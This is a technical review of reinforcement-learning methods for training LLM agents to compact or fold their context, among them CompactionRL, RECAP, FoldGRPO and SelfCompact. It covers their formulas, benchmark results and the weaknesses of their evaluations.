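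*Li²SAO* (2026) later reproduced single-rollout training without the large-scale critic pretraining and traced its weak performance early in training to the untrained critic. It therefore starts with group comparisons and switches to single rollouts once the critic predicts well enough. Single rollouts then helped with long tool interactions but made little difference to single-turn reasoning. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) considers single-rollout training worthwhile for long-horizon work, even though it requires a critic and a token filter tuned for each task.

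CompactionRL also updates its critic twice per model update. It uses one rollout at a time but repeats tasks during training. The GLM-4.5-Air run used 1,405 tasks and 11,092 rollouts, or about eight rollouts per task.

### Averaging over tokens rather than segments

Once every token has an advantage, the algorithm combines the tokens into a single training loss. One option is to average within each segment and then average the segments. With ℓ for the loss on one token, nᵢ for the number of tokens in segment i and M for the number of segments, that gives

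L = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

CompactionRL instead adds up the loss over all tokens and divides by the total number of tokens:

L = (Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ)

The choice makes a big difference to the summary in the example:

| Segment | Tokens | Weight when averaging over segments | Weight when averaging over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before compaction | 6,000 | 1/3 | 6/10 |
| Summary | 1,000 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
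| Work after compaction | 3,000 | 1/3 | 3/10 |

Regardless of how useful the tokens were, segment averaging gives each summary token six times the weight of a token from the first window, and gives the whole rollout three times the weight of an uncompacted one. The rollout counts three times as much because it has three segments instead of one.

Token averaging was the most important choice in CompactionRL's ablations. Without it, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the 59.8% it scored before training.

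SUPO also averages over tokens. ReSum-GRPO averages over segments and still improved its agents, perhaps because it doesn't train on summaries, which would be very short segments and get too much weight.

### Discounting for what comes after a segment

In an unbroken rollout, PPO weights the final reward by (γλ)ᵀ⁻ᵗ when computing the advantage at token t, where T is the last token. If training handles each segment separately, it treats the end of each segment as the end of the task. The last token before the first compaction would then receive the reward at full weight, as though no later decision could have affected the result.

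CompactionRL corrects for this with a discount based on the number of trained tokens that follow the segment:

dᵢ = (γλ)^Nᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later segments, including summaries. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and adjust λ to the length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 l)

With l = 10,000 in the example, λ is 1 − 1/15,000. The discounts at the end of each segment are then:

- Work before compaction: 4,000 tokens follow, so the discount is λ⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.77.
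- Summary: 3,000 tokens follow, so the discount is λ³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82.
- Work after compaction: nothing follows, so the discount is 1.

Discounting continues as usual inside each segment, but because λ is adjusted to the length, the final reward still has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token of the rollout. A fixed λ of 0.95 would reduce that weight to almost nothing within 200 tokens.

The discount is an approximation because it passes back only the final reward. An exact calculation would also pass back every change in the critic's predictions during later segments. For instance, if a summary left out an important fact, the critic's prediction might fall at the start of the next window, and the exact calculation would count part of that drop against the summary.

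The loss is limited when λ is close to 1, because the intermediate predictions then mostly cancel out. In the example, they would have a combined weight of about 0.23 at the end of the first segment, compared with 0.77 for the final reward. The approximation is easy to compute, since each segment needs only a count of the tokens after it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave a more precise method to future work. In their ablation, removing the cross-segment calculation lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 66.4% to 63.0%, so even the approximation seems to help.

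### What CompactionRL gained

Li and colleagues tested GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion). They compared CompactionRL with ordinary PPO and with a version that trained on compacted rollouts but left the summary tokens out of the loss. The SWE-bench Verified scores are again for their 200-problem subset, and each figure is a mean with its standard deviation over repeated evaluations.

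| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified, compaction off | SWE-bench Verified, compaction on | Terminal-Bench 2.0, compaction off | Terminal-Bench 2.0, compaction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, before training | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 13.5 ± 0.9 |
| Flash, ordinary PPO | 52.5 ± 2.5 | 48.2 ± 0.5 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| Flash, summaries not trained | – | 54.5 ± 1.2 | – | 12.4 ± 0.0 |
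| Flash, CompactionRL | – | 56.0 ± 0.4 | – | 20.2 ± 0.9 |
| Air, before training | 57.8 ± 2.1 | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 18.0 ± 2.8 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| Air, ordinary PPO | 58.3 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 20.2 ± 3.7 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |
| Air, summaries not trained | – | 64.5 ± 2.4 | – | 21.7 ± 2.8 |
| Air, CompactionRL | 59.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | – | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

After ordinary PPO, switching compaction on lowered Flash's score by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. With compaction on, it did worse than the model had before training. Ordinary PPO had improved its work within one window but apparently made it worse at continuing from a summary. Air gained from compaction on both benchmarks after ordinary PPO, so training without compaction doesn't always harm a model's use of summaries.

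CompactionRL's headline gains are measured against the untrained models using compaction: 5.5 and 6.7 points for Flash, and 6.6 and 4.9 for Air. A stricter baseline is ordinary PPO with or without compaction, whichever scores higher, since a developer could leave compaction off for Flash. Against that baseline, the gains are all positive but modest, at 3.5 and 3.3 points for Flash, and 3.9 and 2.6 for Air.

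Training the summaries added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air on Terminal-Bench, or about seven and four more of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it added less than two points for either model.

The standard deviations measure only how much a finished model's score varies between evaluations. They don't include the sampling error from the choice of problems, which is over three points for a score of around 66% on 200 problems. Testing every version on the same problems reduces this error in comparisons between them. Li and colleagues also repeated the training with two random seeds and report similar performance, but they don't give the scores.

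The ablations used Air with compaction on:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| SUPO | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |
| CompactionRL without token averaging | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 2.4 |
| CompactionRL without the cross-segment calculation | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 2.4 |

The CompactionRL and SUPO runs used the same 1,405 tasks and both generated about 445 million tokens, with CompactionRL taking slightly less computing time (1,472 GPU-hours against 1,600). But Li and colleagues implemented SUPO themselves, and it gained only 2.0 points on their SWE-bench subset, compared with 8.2 in the experiment on the SUPO poster. The two SUPO experiments used different models, context limits and numbers of windows, so it's hard to know how much of CompactionRL's lead comes from the critic and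 how much from a setting that suited SUPO less well.

Some evidence suggests that CompactionRL's gains come from better continuation after a summary. On problems where both CompactionRL and ordinary PPO triggered compaction, CompactionRL solved 38.1% and ordinary PPO solved 28.6%. Those percentages are consistent with eight and six solved problems out of 21, so the subset may be very small. CompactionRL also needed fewer tool calls and compactions than the version with untrained summaries, which suggests that it spent less time rediscovering what it had already found.

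The benefit depends on compaction being available when the model runs. With compaction off, the trained Air model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench problems, hardly more than the 58.3% solved after ordinary PPO training, also with compaction off.

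## Training signals aimed at the summary itself

The final task reward reflects everything an agent did, so it provides little information about the quality of any one summary. Several newer methods are designed to provide a more direct signal. Most are based on the principle that, after a good summary, the model should act as it would have with the full history. Training software can check this directly because it still has the full history stored.

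### How RECAP measures what a summary loses

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each token the agent wrote after a compaction, RECAP compares the probability the model gave it in the compacted context with the probability the same model would have given it with the original history still in place. In theory the comparison covers all possible next tokens and uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

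KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p is the set of next-token probabilities given the summary, q is the set given the full history, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The result is zero when p and q are equal.

Suppose an agent has already run the tests and can either rerun them or open a source file. With its full history, it would rerun the tests 20% of the time and open the file 80% of the time. If the summary omits the test results, those probabilities might reverse, giving a divergence of 0.83. If the summary includes the results and the probabilities become 30% and 70%, the divergence is only 0.03. With p and q in this order, the measure most heavily penalizes actions that are likely given the summary but unlikely given the full history, such as repeating work.

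Jiang and colleagues call the total over a stretch of work the behaviour distortion of the summary m:

D(m) = E[ Σⱼ KL( π(· | h̃, sⱼ) ‖ π(· | h, sⱼ) ) ]

Here, h̃ is the compacted context, h is the original history, and sⱼ is everything the agent wrote and read between the compaction and token j. The sum ends at the next compaction or at the end of the task. The model with the full history only scores text that the agent has already produced, so RECAP needs no extra rollouts, and training takes about as long as it does without the extra signal. The scoring pass must hold both the old history and the new work, which together can reach nearly twice the agent's context limit.

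The measure looks back only one window. At the second compaction, the "original history" consists of the first summary and the work since then. Any fact the first summary dropped is missing from both sides of the comparison, so its absence adds no measured distortion. If the agent needs that fact in the third window, only the final task reward can penalize the first summary for omitting it.

### Two training signals from one measure

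A change in the model's weights can reduce distortion in two ways. The model may write a better summary, or it may act more sensibly after the same summary. The gradient splits accordingly:

∇J = E[ −D(m) ∇ log π(m | h, request) ] + E[ −∇D(m) ]

J is the negative of the average distortion, so the aim of training is to raise it. The left-hand term gives every token in the summary the same reward, −D(m). Jiang and colleagues estimate the distortion from the agent's single continuation, then subtract the average for the same compaction (first, second and so on) in other attempts at the task.

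The right-hand term trains the actions after the summary, one token at a time. Each token receives the advantage

A = log π(token | full history) − log π(token | compacted context)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the full history but 0.2 after the summary, its advantage is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes it more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the advantage is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. Here the student and teacher are the same model reading different contexts. For agents with compact memories, *MemOPD* (2026) similarly adds token-level supervision from a frozen teacher to the final reward.

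The token-level rule is an approximation because it scores each token by its own match with the teacher and leaves out the token's effect on the text that follows.

RECAP adds these signals to the usual task advantage from GRPO, with a weight λ:

A_total = A_task + λ A_compaction

The published pseudocode averages distortion over the continuation, so a summary doesn't lose reward merely because a lot of work followed it. It also divides each action token's advantage by the number of tokens in the continuation. With 3,000 tokens and λ set to 0.1, the 1.10 above would add about 0.00004 to the token's total advantage, while a success in a group with two successes out of eight contributes 1.73. If the experiments used this scaling, the signal for the actions was extremely weak, and its apparent effect is hard to explain.

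### What RECAP gained

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for 150 steps on each type of task. The 300 coding training tasks came from SWE-smith, which is separate from SWE-bench Verified. The GRPO baseline with compaction also trains its summaries, as SUPO does, but only on the final reward. Each figure is the mean accuracy over four evaluation runs, with its standard deviation.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Context limit | Compaction | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
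|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 128k | Off | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 49.8 ± 2.1 |
| GRPO | 128k | Off | 63.8 ± 3.0 | 55.5 ± 1.2 |
| No further training | 32k | On | 40.7 ± 3.1 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |
| GRPO | 32k | On | 58.2 ± 1.5 | 46.8 ± 1.4 |
| RECAP | 32k | On | 62.8 ± 3.9 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |

RECAP beat the baseline by 4.6 points on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus (about seven of 150 questions) and by 4.3 points on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (about 22 of 500 problems). It came within a point of the 128k agent on search but stayed 4.4 points behind it on coding.

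The researchers then tested the trained agents with other window sizes, keeping the total budget at 128,000 tokens. RECAP had trained with 32k windows and at most three compactions, but what it learned carried over to 16k windows, which can require up to seven. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy stayed at 60–63% from 16k to 64k, and its lead over the GRPO agents was especially large at 16k. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat the GRPO agent trained at 32k at every window size. The agent trained at 128k did well with its full window but much worse when it had to compact.

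The ablations separate the reward for summaries from the lesson for the actions after them:

| Added to GRPO | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | Tool calls | Summary tokens | SWE-bench Verified accuracy | Tool calls | Summary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2% | 23.4 | 1,146 | 46.8% | 158.9 | 966 |
| Summary reward | 56.7% | 23.5 | 1,788 | 47.9% | 180.3 | 917 |
| Action lesson | 60.3% | 21.2 | 468 | 47.1% | 142.3 | 557 |
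| Both | 62.8% | 19.9 | 709 | 51.1% | 145.6 | 1,003 |

Rewarding the summary alone helped little. On search tasks it led to much longer summaries and slightly lower accuracy, perhaps because including more of the history is an easy way to preserve behaviour. The agent improved most when it also learned to act on its summaries.

The choice of λ raises doubts about the coding result. Jiang and colleagues tried four values and picked the best on 100 validation problems. On the SWE-bench Verified test, the scores for λ of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 were 51.1%, 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8%. The middle two are slightly below the baseline's 46.8%. They suggest that longer coding tasks make the weight harder to set, but the fall and rise in scores could also come from chance differences between training runs, which the standard deviations don't cover. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four values beat the baseline.

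### Matching predictions with a frozen agent

RECAP changes the agent as well as its summaries. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) instead trains a separate summariser and leaves the problem-solving model (the solver) unchanged. Its reward, Delta-KL, does not require correct answers.

The solver first reasons about a question for 4,096 tokens, then writes eight sample continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. The summariser condenses everything before the continuations except the last 128 tokens, which stay word for word. A good summary should let the solver predict the stored continuations about as well as it could with all its earlier reasoning. This reverses RECAP's comparison, because the solver writes the continuations with its full history, whereas RECAP's agent writes the text after compaction.

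A plain KL reward turned out to favour summaries that copied the end of the reasoning. Most next words depend on the last few sentences, so copying those sentences predicts them well and loses older results. Cao and Xie therefore compute, for each token i in a continuation, how much worse the solver predicts it from the recent text alone:

wᵢ = max(0, log π(tokenᵢ | full history) − log π(tokenᵢ | recent text only))

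The reward weights each token by the natural log of the ratio between its probability given the full history and its probability given only the recent text. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 2.20, while a token that is equally predictable from either gets zero. This concentrates the reward on tokens that depend on the older history. The reward also ignores cases where the summary predicts a token better than the full history does, so a chance gain on one token can't offset a loss on another. A summary that hits its length limit incurs a penalty.

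With 32,000 tokens of reasoning, the trained summariser beat an untrained one in all nine test settings, by 0.5 to 1.7 points in mathematics and 3.2 to 12.0 points on logic puzzles. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the share of facts from the reasoning that reached the summary rose from 33% to 57%, and the share of missing or inconsistent items in the summary fell from 12.3% to 2.4%. But extra reasoning can make up for weaker summaries, since the trained summariser's advantage in mathematics with the larger solver disappeared at 128,000 tokens. The experiments involved no tools, so they don't show whether the reward helps summaries preserve details such as file edits and test results.

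*REMORY* (Xia, Chen et al., 2026) keeps the ordinary summary and adds a second kind of memory after it. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. REMORY trains a network to produce up to 4,096 new vectors, which match no word but which the frozen agent can process like tokens. The network first learns to store enough information for the agent to repeat a passage. It then reads a history and its summary, and learns to produce vectors that make the agent's predictions match those the agent would make with the full history. People can't read this memory as they can a summary, and users can't read OpenAI's encrypted compaction item either.

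REMORY's clearest result is on SummHay, which tests how well a model finds and cites points in a large set of documents. The extra vectors raised the citation score from 57.0 to 61.0, while an equal amount of extra text left it unchanged. Coverage of the relevant points rose only from 67.6 to 68.0, which suggests that the vectors mainly helped the model connect a claim to its source.

With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the vectors also raised the mean score over five runs from 35.5 to 45.3 on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, and from 33.4 to 41.0 on JobBench, a set of professional tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with only one run per configuration, Qwen solved four more of the 89 tasks with the vectors and GLM-5.3-Flash solved three more. Xia and colleagues report lower costs on most benchmarks, but their estimates leave out the cost of running the memory network.

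### Learning from outcomes with and without compression

Another way to isolate a summary's effect is to compare task outcomes with and without it. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without changing the agent's weights. It runs the agent on the same tasks with and without compression and collects those where the agent succeeds with its full history but fails after compression. A language model compares the two contexts, explains what the compressed one lost, and revises the compressor's written instructions. An optional further round uses successful compressed runs to identify which information the agent needed, so that the instructions can tell the compressor to keep less.

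On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, GPT-4.1 solved 56.0% with its full history and 43.5% with a generic summary prompt. After both rounds of revision it solved 56.5%, and its longest context was about a quarter shorter. But accuracy on the hardest tasks fell from 39.7% to 30.2%. Revising the instructions cost less than $2 per benchmark, plus roughly $20 to run the agent on the training tasks.

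ACON compares whole runs, so it doesn't directly show which of several summaries caused a failure. Wang, Ma and colleagues make a more local comparison in *ReSum: Synergizing LLM Reasoning and Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method shares only a name with the search-agent method ReSum-GRPO. When the model begins a summary unprompted, they remove the phrase that introduced it and let the model continue from the same point. Elsewhere they insert a phrase such as "In summary" and generate another continuation. Training then compares correct answers within and between the groups with and without summaries.

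With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% under GRPO to 41.6%. But the method doesn't compact anything, since the earlier reasoning stays in the context and answers can't exceed 4,096 tokens. It also gives a small bonus for summarising even when the answer is wrong. The results suggest that pausing to summarise can help a model reason, but they don't show whether it can continue after losing the original text. In an agent, branching would also require copying the files and other state at each branch point and running every extra continuation.

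*Self-Credit* (2026) uses summaries to assign credit to earlier actions. The model cites important turns in its summary, and training checks those citations against the outcomes of other attempts before giving the cited turns more weight. This spreads the final reward less uniformly across turns, but the result depends partly on which turns the model cites.

Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, train a separate 4-billion-parameter model to manage another agent's context. Before each step, this manager can rewrite, merge or delete any message, or leave the context unchanged. It learns from the final answer and from simple signals during the task. For example, if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, the edit between the two calls receives a penalty because it may have removed the earlier result. On BrowseComp-Plus,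 an edit receives a bonus if the agent's next search finds a document known to be relevant.

A trained manager raised accuracy on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions from 24.2% to 33.6%, averaged over four agents, while an untrained one lowered it to 22.0%. A trained manager that could only write summaries raised the average to 29.4%, but it reduced GLM-4.5-Air's score from 32.6% to 26.4%. The best way to manage context seems to depend on the agent. After training, the managers left the weakest agent, DeepSeek-V3, with about 1,900 tokens of context on average and the strongest, GLM-4.5-Air, with about 7,000. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max fell between them in order of strength, though four agents are a small sample for establishing a trend. This flexibility requires a lot of extra compute because the manager has to run before every step.

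### When the full history is a poor guide

Training summaries to preserve an agent's full-history behaviour also preserves its mistakes. An agent that has spent sixty steps on a wrong theory of a bug may keep pursuing it while those steps remain in the context. A summary that drops the theory could lead the agent to look for another cause, but RECAP's distortion reward would penalise the summary for that change.

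An experiment by Cao and Xie shows how badly keeping the full history in context can hurt accuracy. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 unrelated multiplication problems to solve in order, so its work on earlier problems could only distract it from later ones. With all that work in context, the model got 46.9% right overall and fewer than 5% of the last few. When the researchers periodically cut the context to the question and the last 256 tokens of work, accuracy rose to 74.0%. A trained summariser raised it to 82.2%.

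The evidence for the same effect is less clear in agents with tools. Kang and colleagues used compression to raise Qwen3-14B's AppWorld score from 25.6% to 33.9%, and attribute the gain to fewer distractions. However, they had also trained that agent on compressed examples, so the shorter context at run time may not explain all of the gain. Yi and colleagues' managers gave weaker agents short contexts, which also fits the distraction explanation.

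But a student can do better than the teacher it imitates. The model with REMORY's vectors was trained to imitate full-context behaviour, yet on SummHay it scored 61.0 for citations, compared with 56.6 with the full documents. It covered fewer of the relevant points when using the vectors, so the two citation scores aren't based on exactly the same set of answers.

Cao and Xie's remedy is to copy the solver only while its context is still short enough for it to reason reliably. ACON learns its main lessons only from cases where the full history led to success. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) instead deletes summary entries that don't come from tool results or earlier memory, so that the agent's unsupported reasoning doesn't become an accepted fact in the next window. A wrong theory would then be less likely to survive, even if the full-history agent's reasoning still relied on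 it.

RECAP has no such filter and relies on the task reward to correct a bad teacher. In principle, this can work. If summaries that drop a distraction lead to more solved tasks, they receive a higher task advantage, which can outweigh the distortion penalty. The teacher also improves during training, since it is the same model. But the correction depends on the final reward, and the noise in that reward was a reason to want a more direct signal. When all eight attempts at a task fail, every task advantage is zero and the model is trained only to copy the teacher, on the tasks where the teacher is least likely to be worth copying. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) gives the related warning that, in self-distillation, a larger disagreement between teacher and student doesn't necessarily make an update more useful.

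The task reward is therefore only a partial answer, and RECAP's experiments hardly test it. On both benchmarks, agents with a 128k window and no compaction outscored agents that used compaction, before and after GRPO training, so the full history was probably worth copying. A harder test would use histories so long that the agent does worse with them than without them.

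## Context folding and models that choose when to compact

Context folding shortens the history when a subtask ends, and the model decides where each subtask begins and ends. A token threshold, by contrast, can start a compaction at any point in the work, including halfway through a search. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, by Sun, Lu and colleagues, presents context folding along with FoldGRPO, a version of GRPO that trains models to use it.

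### Branch and return

The agent has two extra tools, `branch` and `return`. To start a subtask, it calls `branch` with a short label and a detailed instruction. It then works on the subtask with its ordinary tools and can still read the main history. When it finishes, it calls `return` with a message about the outcome. The harness removes the steps inside the branch from the context and appends this message to the history from before the branch. Any changes the agent made to files remain.

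If the agent opens a branch at step 2 and returns at step 4, the folded history is

F(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄, o₄) = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₄)

Here a₂ is the branch call, a₄ is the return call, and o₄ is the message as it appears in the main context.

Folding makes better use of the server's cache than compaction does. After a return, everything up to the branch call is identical to an earlier prompt, so the server only has to process the returned message.

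The main context is meant for planning, while the branches do the searching, editing and testing. A branch can't open another branch. The setup resembles a lead agent delegating work to subagents, except that each branch inherits the main context and only one runs at a time. Sun and colleagues also trained a version with parallel branches, which read more web pages (110 versus 80) but scored about the same.

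### Token counts in a small coding task

Suppose an agent with a context limit of 32,768 tokens has to fix a date parser that drops time zones. The instructions and the issue take up 3,000 tokens. The agent opens three branches in turn, and each needs 200 tokens for the branch call and 300 for the return message.

| Subtask | Main context before | Work in the branch | Context just before the fold | Main context after |
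|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty function | 3,000 | 10,000 | 13,500 | 3,500 |
| Write the fix | 3,500 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Run the tests and repair failures | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,500 | 4,500 |

An agent that kept everything in context would need 40,000 tokens for the same work and would hit the limit while running the tests. The folding agent never holds more than 19,500 tokens and ends with 4,500. In a real search run that Sun and colleagues describe, folding four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

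The first return message might name the faulty function, its file and two other modules that call it. If it left out the two modules, the agent might discover them only when their tests failed. A return message can lose information, as a summary can, but only from one subtask, because the rest of the main context stays word for word.

Folding also limits the size of each subtask. With 4,500 tokens in the main context, a branch has about 28,000 left. A subtask that needs 40,000 won't fit in a branch unless the agent splits it first.

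### How FoldGRPO trains the agent

FoldGRPO maximises

J = E[ (1 / Σᵢ|τᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢₜ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢₜ ) ]

where |τᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i and Aᵢₜ is the advantage of token t. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping this ratio limits how far one update can push a token. Training computes both probabilities from the folded history F.

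The advantage adds a process reward Q to the final task reward R:

Aᵢₜ = ( clip(Rᵢ + Qᵢₜ, 0, 1) − mean(R) ) / std(R)

Q is zero unless the agent breaks one of three rules. Sun and colleagues added these rules because the agent didn't learn useful folding from the final reward alone.

| Penalty | When it applies | Tokens it covers | Q | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded tokens | The main context exceeds half the limit | The main thread, except turns that open a branch | −1 | The agent does long searches or edits in the main context and runs out of room |
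| Out of scope | GPT-5-nano judges that a branch went beyond its subtask | The whole branch | −0.2 | The agent finishes a subtask but carries on with other work in the same branch |
| Failed call | A tool call fails | That turn | −1 | The agent makes invalid tool calls |

GPT-5-nano judges a branch by its instruction and return message, so a branch that strayed from its instruction could go unpenalized if the message doesn't show it.

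The clipping in the advantage formula also limits the penalties to successful rollouts, because a failed rollout's reward is already zero. If two of eight rollouts succeed, an out-of-scope branch in a successful rollout gets an advantage of 1.27 instead of 1.73, while unfolded tokens get −0.58, the same as a failed rollout. If all eight fail, the penalties have no effect, so the agent learns nothing about folding from its hardest tasks.

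The penalties changed the agent's behaviour considerably:

| Training | Finished within the limit (search / coding) | Main context, tokens (search / coding) | Branches in scope (search / coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.6% / 78.1% | 12,195 / 47,475 | 77.4% / 47.3% |
| Plain GRPO | 73.8% / 61.2% | 22,285 / 48,908 | 76.2% / 41.9% |
| FoldGRPO | 93.5% / 96.2% | 7,752 / 8,885 | 89.5% / 75.4% |

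With only the final reward, the agent finished fewer tasks than before training and let its main context grow. (The two largest coding figures exceed the stated limit of 32,768 tokens, so they can't be the length of a single window under that limit.)

### Folding against a long window and against summaries

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, ByteDance's open model, and compared folding with a ReAct agent, which keeps its whole history, and a summary agent, which compacts when its window is full. They tested search on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and used another 680 for training. They tested coding on SWE-bench Verified.

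| Agent | Context limit | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32k | GRPO | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| ReAct | 327k | None | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| ReAct | 327k | GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary | 32k, up to 10 summaries | None | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| Summary | 32k, up to 10 summaries | GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 32k, up to 10 branches | None | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding | 32k, up to 10 branches | GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
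| Folding | 32k, up to 10 branches | FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The comparison is fairer than most because the agents used the same base model, training data and hyperparameters, and the long-window, summary and folding agents all had a total budget of about 327,000 tokens. But only the folding agent got process rewards, so its lead over the trained summary agent (9.3 points on search and 3.0 on coding) reflects both folding and the extra supervision.

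The plain GRPO rows show the effect of folding without the process rewards. Folding beat summaries by 4.0 points on search, or six questions, and by 1.4 on coding. It beat the long window by 2.7 points on search but trailed it by 1.0 on coding. Adding the process rewards raised folding's scores by 5.3 points on search and 1.6 on coding. (The paper's text gives the search gain as 7.7, which doesn't match its table.) With 150 questions, each search score has a sampling error of about four points, so folding's own advantage is uncertain. The evidence for FoldGRPO as a whole is stronger on search, but on coding it beat the trained long-window agent by only three problems out of 500.

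The FoldGRPO agent also made more tool calls than the trained long-window agent, despite their equal budgets. It made 19.2 calls per search question and 96.5 per coding problem, compared with 10.2 and 55.4. Some of its lead may come from working longer, although the method is partly meant to teach the agent to keep working.

The claim that the active context is ten times smaller compares the two limits, 32,768 and 327,680 tokens, not how much context the agents used. By default, a search returns ten results of up to 512 tokens each, so ten searches return at most about 51,000 tokens. The long-window agent's typical search history was therefore probably far shorter than its limit.

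The prompt had a larger effect than any of the training. The untrained model scored 47.8% with the researchers' search instructions and about 8% with the benchmark's default instructions.

Folding carried over to longer tasks. When Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into one task, the agent opened an average of 32.6 branches, though it had never used more than ten in training.

### Asking the model whether to compact

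Context folding requires the agent to plan in subtasks. A simpler change is to keep ordinary compaction but let the model influence its timing.

Summarizing on a fixed schedule can lead an agent to wrong answers. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that needed four facts to identify a mushroom. The agent had verified all four when a scheduled summary dropped them, and it guessed the wrong mushroom. The paper also tracks a small Qwen model's answers to competition mathematics problems through twelve scheduled summaries. Answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real system could do this, since it would need to know the right answer, but the difference shows how much badly timed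 summaries can lower accuracy.

SelfCompact involves no training. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to decide whether to compact and gives it a short list of conditions. The model should compact when it has resolved a subtask or is converging on an answer, and should continue when it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It has to support its decision with quotations from its history. If it decides to continue, the harness deletes that prompt and the reply.

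The list of conditions matters more than letting the model choose when to compact. Averaged over three search benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 36.6% without compaction and 41.5% with a fixed trigger. It scored 41.0% when it could compact at any point but had no list, and 46.4% with the list. With the list, two larger models also gained about 4.5 points over a fixed trigger.

According to the abstract, SelfCompact achieves these results "at a fraction of the token cost" of fixed summaries, but the savings on search are relative to using no compaction. SelfCompact cost slightly more per question than a fixed trigger for two of the three models ($0.07 against $0.05, and $0.08 against $0.06) and slightly less for the third.

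### NVIDIA's comparison of four models

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible tool in NOOA, NVIDIA's open-source harness. The tool lets the model replace any range of past events with a summary. The harness archives the originals, and the model can retrieve them later.

The baseline was ordinary compaction, in which the harness had the history summarised when the context reached 80% of its budget, but kept the initial instructions and the last ten events. In the model-driven version, the model received information on how full its context was, instructions to consider compacting only above 85%, and a warning near the limit. The budgets ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

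The clearest gain was on OfficeQA Pro v2, a set of 90 questions about US federal finances that the agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. With a 32,000-token budget, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with harness-driven compaction and 56% when it managed its own context. Kimi K3 improved only from 41% to 43%, but it processed 41% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than its baseline at small budgets. The differences shrank as the budget grew. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions, the differences were small and appeared only at the tightest budgets.

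| Model | Tasks in which it compacted | Typical reduction in context | Compactions it later reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42–53% | 3.7× | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 42–53% | 2.1× | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42–53% | 1.8× | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 1.5× | 14% |

The percentages in the first column are ranges across the three models. When the warning appeared at a 64,000-token budget, Opus usually gave an answer and stopped, while the other models usually compacted and continued.

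Devoto and colleagues suggest that training relevant to managing context may explain GPT-6.1 Sol's results, but they call this a conjecture. They did no training themselves and don't know how the developers trained any of the four models, so the results don't establish that GPT-6.1 Sol had learned to manage its context and Opus hadn't.

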